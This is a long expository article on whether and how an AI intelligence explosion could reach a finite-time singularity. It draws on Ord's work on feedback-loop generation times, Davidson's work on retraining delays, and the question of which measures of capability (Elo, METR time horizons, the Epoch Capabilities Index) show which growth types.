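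How much else outsiders notice depends on where the computing comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter computes more and more efficiently, and outsiders might watch safely from a distance. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers, and outsiders have to compete for it or flee. Hutter considers present growth a mixture of both. He also expects competition among insiders to favour those who want more computing, which makes it hard to assume that an explosion would stay purely inward.

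Chalmers considered confining AI to a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, though even observing such a world lets information out. He concluded that complete isolation would be impossible or at least pointless, since a system is useful to people only if it affects them.

Such effects largely answer the question about the falling tree. An intelligence explosion has to be rapid, and whether it is rapid depends on whose time is used to measure it. If A measures intelligence, the same 1,600-fold rise takes 156 years for the insiders and less than four for the outsiders. The outsiders could tell from what the society did in those years that an explosion had occurred, but they might not be able to tell whether the minds inside had become more intelligent or had only had more time to think.

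### Does thinking for longer count as intelligence?

In his 2010 article, Chalmers assumes that greater speed alone doesn't count as greater intelligence. Speed and intelligence could each explode without the other, although the two explosions work particularly well together. In his example, each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. As in the doubling argument, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, so both speed and intelligence grow beyond any finite level.

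Speed and intelligence grow at very different rates. After 26 generations, less than two seconds remain before year four, and the machines are 67 million times as fast as the first one but only about twelve times as intelligent. Insiders would have watched that twelvefold rise over 52 subjective years. Outsiders would see almost only a speed explosion, even though the model also contains an intelligence singularity.

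Yet speed alone can look a lot like intelligence. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would be about as far above us as we are above a dog, if not further. But a simulation of the whole project, running about 158 million times faster than life, would achieve the same thing, and the physicists inside it would experience five years of work.

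This seems to conflict with Vinge's sped-up dog, which may never arrive at a human insight. But the physicists could solve their problem given enough time, and the dog perhaps couldn't. If a mind could eventually solve a problem, an outsider with a deadline has little reason to care whether the answer comes from a faster mind or a better one. Extra speed doesn't help with a problem the mind could never solve. Many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing, but Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off short of the best possible answer.

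Chalmers suggests separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms as far as possible, then stipulating which of them count as intelligence. Outsiders could try to separate them by slowing the simulation down to human speed. If the insiders then did no better than human researchers with the same information, their advantage had come from speed. Outsiders should run this test early, because by calendar year 3.9 in the quadratic example, a day's delay would give the insiders another four and a half subjective years.

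## Improvement in discrete cycles

The factories in Hutter's scenario take calendar time to turn a design into chips, and training a new AI model takes time too. A smooth equation such as dA/dt = f(A) ignores these delays, because it assumes every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In August 2026, Ord argued that this assumption leaves out the length of the feedback loop, which largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

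He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. People often can't hear such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In AI development, one step can last months or years.

Two sequences of numbers describe growth in steps. A_n is the capability level after n trips around the loop, starting from A_0. T_n is the generation time of the nth trip, meaning the calendar time of one full cycle in which AI helps to build its improved successor. If each cycle adds f(A) to the level, then

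A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

and the nth cycle ends at time T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n.

### Cycles of fixed length

Suppose every cycle takes a year, A starts at 1, and each cycle adds the square of the current level. The smooth version of this rule, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after exactly one year. With yearly steps, A is only 2 by then, and it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four years. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, which is double-exponential growth. After ten years A has 209 digits but is still finite.

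No other rule for the gain makes the level infinite in finite time either, because only finitely many one-year cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If the gain is e^A, the level grows like a tower of exponentials that gets one exponential taller every year, but it stays finite. The same holds if cycles vary in length but never get shorter than some minimum, even one second.

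The difference comes from compounding. The table shows a level A that starts at 1 and grows for one year, with the gain added once, in 12 or 365 instalments, or continuously. The yearly rate of gain equals A in the first column, as with a savings account paying 100% interest, and A² in the second.

| Gains compound | Rate of gain A | Rate of gain A² |
|---|---|---|
| once a year | 2 | 2 |
| monthly | 2.61 | 6.9 |
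| daily | 2.71 | about 84 |
| continuously | 2.72 | no finite value |

When improvement comes in monthly or even yearly steps, a smooth equation still approximates exponential growth well. It approximates hyperbolic growth very badly near the singularity, because the singularity depends on gains compounding infinitely often in a finite time.

### When steps can still reach infinity

A singularity becomes possible again if cycles get shorter quickly enough. Ord proved that A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without bound from cycle to cycle. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many ever-shorter stages.

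If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If A has an upper bound, it never passes that bound, however many cycles there are. If the total is finite and A has no upper bound, A passes any given level after finitely many cycles, all of which end before the total time has elapsed.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 after the first three cycles and a 620-digit number after the fourth, just over two years in. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

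In the second example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, while the total gain grows without limit, although very slowly. So A becomes infinite in year 100.6. If A starts at 1, it reaches about 70 in year 50 and about 1,050 one day before the singularity.

By year 50 of this example, each cycle would last about as long as light takes to cross an atomic nucleus. Any physical process would have reached a limit long before then, and the first example passes the level of that limit within two years.

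The border between the two cases is the same one Moravec found for smooth equations. Cycles whose lengths shrink as 1/(n · log n) take infinite time in total, while those that shrink as 1/(n · (log n)²) take a finite time. Solomonoff's doublings, which take two years, one year, six months and so on, easily meet the Zeno condition, so his argument works in steps as well as in a smooth model, provided nothing stops the cycles from shrinking.

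### Why doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually track doubling time, which combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. Under the squaring rule with one-year cycles, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first cycle, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. It keeps halving every year and approaches zero, but there is no singularity.

On the hyperbola with r = 2, the doubling time halves with every doubling. Here it halves with every cycle, and each cycle contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, so each cycle still takes a year. A chart of doubling time against calendar date wouldn't show whether each doubling had helped speed up the next.

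Doubling time can also mislead in the other direction. In the example with tiny gains, it lengthens from one year to about 26 years and starts to shrink only around year 63. Someone who watched it for the first 50 years would conclude that growth was slowing permanently, although the curve has a singularity.

### Cycles that shorten by a tenth

Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, each later one is 10% shorter than the last, and every cycle doubles A. The cycle lengths then add up to 12/0.1 = 120 months, so A becomes infinite after ten years.

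| Cycles completed | Months elapsed | Length of next cycle | A, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 months | 1 |
| 10 | 78 | 4.2 months | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 105 | 6 weeks | about 1 million |
| 30 | 115 | 15 days | about 1 billion |
| 38 | 118 | 6.7 days | about 275 billion |

Now suppose no cycle can take less than a week. This minimum takes effect after cycle 38, about two months before month 120, when A would otherwise become infinite. From cycle 39 on, A doubles every week, which is exponential growth at 52 times the initial rate. At month 120, A is about 140 trillion times its starting level.

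The two histories are identical until month 118, so the only way to tell beforehand whether cycle length has a floor is to study what happens during a cycle and which parts of it could go faster.

The effect of a floor on cycle length depends on how much each cycle improves intelligence. Growth is exponential if each cycle multiplies intelligence by a constant factor, as here, and linear if each cycle adds a constant amount. Under the squaring rule, growth would continue as a double exponential in weekly steps.

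Ord thinks it very likely that generation times have a floor, and plausible that each cycle multiplies A by a constant factor. Together these suggest an explosion in phases. At first people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, generation times shorten towards machine timescales and growth is super-exponential. Once generation times reach the floor, growth is exponential again, at a machine pace. Finally A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

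During the super-exponential phase, the growth rate climbs faster and faster at first, then more slowly as generation times approach their minimum. A hyperbola fitted to the early part would therefore overestimate later growth.

The machine-paced phase may be short or absent. In the example, a ceiling at a quadrillion times the starting level would allow only about twelve weekly doublings. A ceiling at a billion times the starting level would end growth before cycles shortened to a week, so A would go straight from super-exponential growth to levelling off.

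### Chance and the date of a singularity

Real improvements arrive at irregular intervals. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which they come at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by some factor, and the average wait for the next one falls as A rises, with no lower limit. Randomness doesn't change whether the model has a singularity, but it can make the date very uncertain.

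With illustrative numbers, the smooth version becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If progress consists of many 1% improvements, the singularity falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months with 90% probability. If it consists of doublings, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if it consists of tenfold jumps, 6.9 to 57 months. The range is wider for a few large steps because the delays of many small steps tend to average out.

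### Overlapping cycles

Ord's steps happen one after another, but in real development they overlap, because researchers look for improvements to the next model while the current one trains. Enough overlap might seem to bring back the smooth equation and its singularity.

Overlapping the cycles does not allow a finite-time singularity, as long as every improvement takes some fixed time to contribute to the next. Suppose a company releases a new model every month, but each needs three months of training. Releases come three times as often as they would without overlap, but an idea found today still takes three months to reach the AI systems doing the research. That three-month delay is the relevant cycle time.

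Li and colleagues, who cite Ord, also model the limiting case of overlap, in which research is continuous but the AI systems doing it embody only what was known a fixed time D earlier. They prove that A stays finite at every date, however small D is. With the strength of feedback they assume, A grows double-exponentially, and a three-month delay makes log A double about every 6.4 months in the long run. Solving the equation with their numbers shows that A is only about ten times its starting level after 16.7 months, when it becomes infinite in the version without a delay.

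Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit in a separate model with a delay. He starts with a small extra gain in AI research capability and calculates how much further gain it produces after one cycle, allowing for research getting harder. If the further gain is larger than the original, the effect compounds. Burtsev's ratio R compares the feedback with the growing difficulty. More researchers or computing make the gain compound faster, but it can never grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. For example, if R is 2 and the cycle takes a year, the gain can at most double each year, and only a shorter cycle could raise that limit.

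The proof by Li and colleagues applies only if all feedback passes through the delay. They say it does not cover a system that also has a channel through which improvements take effect immediately. Such channels are the basis of a more serious objection to Ord's conclusion.

### Does retraining stop an explosion?

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asked what happens if AI does all the research on AI software but must train each new model from scratch. He tentatively concluded that retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it, and he called the work a rough research note.

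Davidson estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the true number could be as low as two or above ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, training must also take half as long. Each doubling in efficiency halves the computing needed to train an equally capable model, so AI developers can use a sixth doubling to speed up training instead of making a better model.

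If retraining means that the pace of software progress doubles after every six software doublings instead of every five, the returns exponent r falls from 1.2 to about 1.17 and the singularity is about 20% further away. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every software doubling, retraining lowers r from 2 to 1.5 and doubles the wait. Davidson assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips to finish it sooner, and says that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

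He also built a toy model in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The delay is much more than 20% because training runs are still long when the explosion begins, whereas in Davidson's first argument they have already been getting shorter. The delay from retraining therefore depends on whether automation comes suddenly or gradually.

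These results are compatible with Ord's theorem. In Davidson's calculation, training times shrink towards zero, so their total can be finite. Ord expects them to reach a minimum, after which progress would stop accelerating, at least if each cycle multiplies capability by a constant. Both accept that growth could speed up greatly before then, and neither expects real capabilities to become infinite. They disagree about how long the acceleration could last, and Davidson's calculation can't settle this because it assumes that training times can keep shrinking.

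### Improvements without retraining

Some improvements need no new training run. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running a finished model, and perhaps fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with a relatively small amount of further training. Davidson left these out of his analysis of retraining and thought they could allow a very fast explosion even if training stayed slow.

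Ord agrees that such loops can be extremely short, since an AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But he expects these loops to run out of gains quickly, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He thinks repeatedly redesigning the scaffold around an unchanged model is very unlikely to lead to unlimited progress.

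Under his theorem, the fast loop of scaffold redesigns may meet the Zeno condition without producing unbounded growth, while retraining may allow unbounded growth but take too long per cycle. Suppose the first redesign raises capability by half the model's original level, the next by a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Capability never quite doubles, however fast the redesigns come. The developers then have to train a new model before the scaffold can bring another large gain, so the pace of training runs limits long-run growth.

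Ord gives no measurements to support his judgement about where the gains are. His claim is more convincing for scaffolds than for post-training methods as a whole, because some of those methods change the model itself. A fast loop that can't go on forever could still raise capability a hundredfold before it stopped. That could be an intelligence explosion within a single training cycle, though not a singularity.

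### How long real cycles take

The loops that could contribute to recursive self-improvement differ greatly in length. Ord says a better scaffold takes seconds, a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips) takes decades. AI might shorten each loop by a substantial factor, but he thinks each would probably still need some minimum time.

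For the middle of this range, Forethought estimated in March 2025 that training a leading model took about three months and that one to two years passed between releases of frontier models. Neither figure is the generation time, because the first leaves out the research before training and the testing after it, and the second may include commercial decisions about when to release. The generation time may be shorter than the interval between releases, since a company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, or longer if cycles overlap.

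Some parts of a cycle, such as checking results, don't shorten just because AI produces ideas faster. Li and colleagues report that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and that three were removed from the collection a day later because of a sign error. Many, but not all, of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. Experiments on AI systems can take longer to check than proofs, because someone has to run the experiments.

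Better training data may also take longer to make. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that developers now get much of their high-quality data from people, and that AI beyond the human level would have to make better data from scratch. It predicts that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. In Ord's terms, slower data production rules out a singularity only if it sets a minimum time that later improvements can't reduce.

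Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the subsequent reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Such reports would be most useful if they split each cycle into research, training, testing and deployment. A cycle that had fallen from twelve months to six might be able to halve again, or it might already consist mostly of steps that nobody knows how to speed up.

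## How the measure of intelligence affects the growth type

Generation time is in months whichever test researchers use for AI, but the capability level A has no natural unit, so someone has to choose a scale for it. A different scale can stretch the vertical axis of a chart, which can change the growth type just as stretching the horizontal axis can.

Chess is a simple example. Players state their strength in Elo points, and the gap d between two ratings predicts the odds, meaning the points the stronger player wins for every point the weaker one wins (a draw gives each half a point):

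odds = 10^(d/400)

Suppose a program gains 100 Elo points a year on an opponent that never improves.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but they show different types of growth. The Elo lead rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, multiplying by 1.78 every year, and the share of points levels off just below 100%.

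### Felten's straight line

In a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although their computing power had grown exponentially and their algorithms had improved at a similar rate. Good had claimed that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. Felten replied that designing machines might be like chess, where exponential gains in intelligence bring only linear gains in performance. If A is the designer's intelligence, its speed of growth would then be proportional to log A, and A would grow roughly like t · log t, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found this plausible but didn't claim to know it.

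Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the arithmetic and defined "ExpElo" as the exponential of Elo. ExpElo makes the same predictions as Elo but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Felten still considered Elo the natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are all 200 Elo points wide.

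An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord considers Elo less fundamental than Bradley-Terry strength, by which chess programs have improved exponentially. He leaves open whether there is any fact about which scale is more natural.

The evenly spaced classes show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not how gains in design ability add up, which Felten's conclusion depends on. Suppose design ability is log A, as he assumes. If each unit of it adds a fixed number of points to A per year, A grows like t · log t. But if each unit adds a fixed percentage, then dA/dt = A · log A, and A grows as a double exponential despite the same diminishing returns. Neither version has a singularity. Moore's law records percentage gains, so the second assumption is at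 least as reasonable for computing.

### Where unbounded measures agree

Taking the logarithm of A turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into an exponential. The logarithm of a hyperbola grows more slowly than the hyperbola but still becomes infinite at the same time, because log A exceeds any finite level once A is large enough. For example, when the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/2) reaches a million, its natural logarithm is only 13.8, but both become infinite at year two.

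Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one measure has a singularity, any similar measure has one on the same date, because both track the same events over the same time. However, one can grow super-exponentially while the other does not. For example, if A is a double exponential, log A grows only exponentially.

The blow-up integral gives the same answer. Let B = h(A) be the new measure, with h smooth and always rising. When A gains dA, B gains h′(A) · dA at a speed of h′(A) · f(A). Dividing the gain by the speed gives dA/f(A), the same time as before, because h′(A) cancels.

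Raising A to a power changes its growth less than taking its logarithm does. If A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, and B = A^m with m positive, then B grows at a rate proportional to B raised to the power 1 + (r−1)/m. Squaring the measure therefore changes an exponent of 2 to 1.5 and an exponent of 1/2 to 0.75. For any positive m, exponential growth (r = 1) stays exponential, and all other exponents stay on the same side of 1.

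Early data can still look very different on two similar measures. Suppose A starts above 1 and follows a power law with r = 1.1, which has a singularity. Then B = log A grows at a speed proportional to e^(B/10), so a 1% rise in B raises its speed by about B/10 percent. That is less than 1% until A passes about 22,000. Estimates based on log A would show diminishing returns up to that point, while estimates based on A would show increasing returns throughout. A measure and its logarithm show the same signature only at high enough levels, although Ord writes that one would look for the same signature on both.

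Changing how time is measured can create a singularity or postpone one forever, because it changes the date on which each level of intelligence is reached. Switching between similar measures of intelligence has less effect, since the dates stay the same and only the numbers assigned to the levels change.

### Measures with a ceiling

Two measures can rank every system in the same order but give different growth types. For example, 1 − 1/A ranks systems in the same order as A but never passes 1. If A follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/2), with t in years, then 1 − 1/A equals t/2, a straight line that reaches 1 at year two.

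Hutter gives an example in which changing the measure turns linear growth into a singularity. Suppose perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t. The best program reaches perfection at t = 1 without an explosion. If we instead measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany this singularity. He finds the original scale more plausible because the program at time t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than the one at time t.

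Elo also has an upper limit in chess. In Felten's simplified example, a player errs on 1% of moves and games last fifty moves, so the player makes one error every two games and plays half of them perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, the player scores at least a quarter of all the points from those games, and so is at most about 200 Elo points below perfect play. Citing research by Ken Regan, Felten placed perfect play at around 3600 and the best programs of early 2018 at 3400 to 3500. Ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he expected them to flatten within a few years. If Elo has an upper limit, so does its exponential, so progress measured on an exponential scale would flatten too.

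For a more practical example, suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks and its error rate falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Error rate | Tasks per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 2% | 50 |
| 4.9 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 5 | 0% | no finite value |

The number of tasks per error follows 10/(1 − t/5), a hyperbola with r = 2. Engineers use a closely related measure, the mean time between failures, which is also hyperbolic if the system works at a steady pace. Both measures become infinite in year five, which means only that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks.

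The growth type depends on how the error rate falls. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* describes error rates that fall exponentially, which makes the time between failures grow exponentially, without a singularity. Felten was more interested in the value of the answers. A system worse than people adds no value if people can do the job instead, and one that makes almost no errors can add little more by improving. If the error rate halves every year, 87.5% of the possible benefit arrives within three years of the system overtaking people. On a chart covering a long enough period, the rise in benefit looks like a single step.

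### Coordinate singularities

Ord calls the infinity in the time between failures a coordinate singularity, like the one at a black hole's horizon, because it disappears when we measure accuracy instead. An essential singularity, like the one at a black hole's centre, would remain after such a change of measure.

Real singularities are harder to distinguish from artefacts of the scale for intelligence than for black holes. A scale such as 1 − 1/A removes the infinity from any curve, so the existence of a finite scale can't show that a singularity is an artefact. For a black hole, physicists can calculate the curvature of spacetime, which doesn't depend on the coordinates and becomes infinite at the centre but not at the horizon. Intelligence has no agreed equivalent. The best substitute is to ask what else changes as A goes to infinity. When the error rate reaches zero, nothing else has to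 become infinite, and the system carries on working.

Ord applies this reasoning to other narrow measures. If A measures open-ended progress in one domain, t\* may be the date on which that domain's problems are effectively solved. He extends the warning to effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a program can check. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. A system could then pass through a completed singularity in effective compute without being better than people in every domain.

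### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

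To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then runs each model about eight times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, it then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If L is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

odds of success = (h/L)^α

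where α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With α = 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model succeeds on two-thirds of two-hour tasks and one-third of eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo, with the task as the opponent and log h as the model's rating. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore linear growth in the rating.

According to METR (2026), the horizon measures the human labour that an AI system can replace, not how long the system can work alone. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would.

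The note also mentions "a good argument" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task people can, would have an infinite horizon. If it succeeds more than half the time on tasks of any length, no task length brings its success rate down to 50%. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

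*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* disputes this. If each hour of a task carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of success falls to 50% at 69 hours. If the hourly chance is 0.1%, it falls to 50% at 693 hours. Greater intelligence might lower the risk, but if some risk remains and doesn't die away as the task goes on, the system will fail at a long enough task. Whether the horizon can diverge depends on what limits it now. METR's three-second example is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour example is to make a trading program run thirty times faster. The longer task has more steps and is also harder, so the horizon reflects both consistency and the ability to solve difficult problems.

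Ord thinks that even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. A system doesn't need perfect reliability to have an infinite 50% horizon, because succeeding on 60% of tasks at every length would be enough. A system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing. It could also have a short horizon for tasks outside the benchmark. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and it puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

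Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so its divergence would probably not bring generation times down towards zero. The horizon is therefore a poor choice for A in a model of feedback, even if it is useful for tracking progress.

METR couldn't observe a divergence with its current tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

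Treating the horizon itself as the amount of intelligence also leads to strange comparisons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. On that scale, the step from one version to the next was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so an exponentially growing horizon may correspond to a steady rise in ability. The comparison is a good reason not to equate the horizon with intelligence, but it doesn't show that the horizon's logarithm is a better measure.

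### Percentages and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a system gets right, which can't exceed 100%. If capability grew hyperbolically, the score would typically follow an S-shaped curve, slowing near the top while capability was still accelerating. A slowdown near 100% therefore doesn't show that AI progress is slowing. On METR's tasks, according to the essay, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score. The tasks range from one second to a little over 20 hours, or about sixteen doublings, which together cover nearly the whole scale.

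Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model of capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D, the index assumes

odds of success = e^(a · (C − D))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch fits C, D and a for all models and benchmarks together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests.

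A point on the index has meaning only relative to the two models Epoch AI used to set the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so a steady rise in the index and an exponential rise in the horizon could describe the same progress.

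The zero point of Epoch's index is also arbitrary, so a doubling of the index doesn't mean that capability has doubled. GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch changed the scale. Moving the zero again would change any doubling time calculated from the index, but it could not create or remove a singularity.

The essay's main objection to the index is that the equal intervals come from the assumed curve. Other curves may fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If we know only the order of the models, we can't tell whether the scale should have a ceiling. Epoch states that the index has no maximum, but this follows from the formula, in which a score of 100% requires infinite C. A benchmark score that rose steadily to 100% would make C infinite on the day it got there. This would be another coordinate singularity, and a harder benchmark would make the estimate finite again.

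### A ceiling on intelligence itself

A machine with a perfect score on one benchmark can still improve at other tasks. Hutter discusses a broader measure, universal intelligence, which is based on the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected performance averaged over every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more. The value always lies between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible value, but no computer can run it, so real machines can only get closer to that value.

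Hutter writes that, at face value, a bounded scale of intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He thinks this would certainly be true in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because perfect play is easy to learn and a faster player can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end takes far too much computing, so programs can keep improving without reaching it. The real world is vastly richer than chess, and Hutter is unsure whether a bounded scale describes intelligence in it well.

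One of his doubts is that small differences near the top of the scale might matter enormously. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survive or gain power. Another reason for doubt is how the measure weights environments. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so a complicated world like ours may count for almost nothing in the average. An agent could go from helpless to unbeatable in our world while its universal intelligence hardly changed.

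An intelligence explosion only has to take machines far beyond the human level, so a high enough ceiling wouldn't prevent one. On a scale with a maximum of 1, machines could reach up to a thousand times the human score if people scored 0.001, but at most about 11% more than the human score if people scored 0.9. Hutter also doubts that people are already close to the maximum and sees no good argument that they are, but he can't rule it out. He notes that behaviour once considered irrational often turns out to be rational once the right goal is identified, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they seem.

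## Which growth type the automation of AI research would produce

Economists who model the automation of AI research mostly track software efficiency, A, rather than intelligence. They assume that AI systems can already do research about as well as people, and define A as the amount of research a given stock of chips can do. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, A has doubled. The growth type of A depends on how much each researcher's output falls as more are added, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

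### Research labour and harder ideas

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in a whole economy. In Ord's notation,

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed workforce, every doubling of A divides the relative growth rate by 2^β, a fall of 29% if β is 0.5.

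With a fixed human workforce, r is therefore 1 − β, and growth is polynomial when β is between 0 and 1 and slower still when β is above 1. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

AI researchers change the result because their number depends on A. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = C · A, and

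dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the relative growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is less than β. Solomonoff's doubling argument is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives r = 2.

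Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some writers have assumed it is, citing Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### One case on each side of the threshold

Two published pairs of values for λ and β put r on opposite sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to the chess program Stockfish and found a λ of about 0.39 and a β of about 0.48, so r would be 0.92. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, derives a β of 0.32 for software from a λ of 0.4, so r would be 1.08.

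In the table, efficiency always starts out growing at 110% a year, the continuous rate at which it would triple every year.

| Years for A to grow | Stockfish values, fixed human workforce | Stockfish values, AI workforce | *GATE* values, fixed human workforce | *GATE* values, AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 49 | 8.5 | 23 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,370 | 24 | 234 | 7.6 |
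| to infinity | never | never | never | 11.4 |

With an AI workforce, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last with the Stockfish values and 5% less time with the *GATE* values. The two cases reach the first tenfold rise about five months apart. AI researchers greatly speed up growth on both sides of the threshold. Even with the Stockfish values, they bring a thousandfold gain 41 years sooner than a fixed human workforce would.

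The threshold is harder to reach while people do part of the work. Suppose AI supplies a share s of research labour, a fixed number of people supply the rest, and the two are interchangeable. A 1% rise in A then raises total labour by only s%, so r at that moment is 1 + λ·s − β. With the *GATE* values, r exceeds 1 only when AI supplies more than 80% of the labour. Ord mentions that Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled such a mixture, with AI's share rising as it becomes more efficient.

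### More researchers, not better ones

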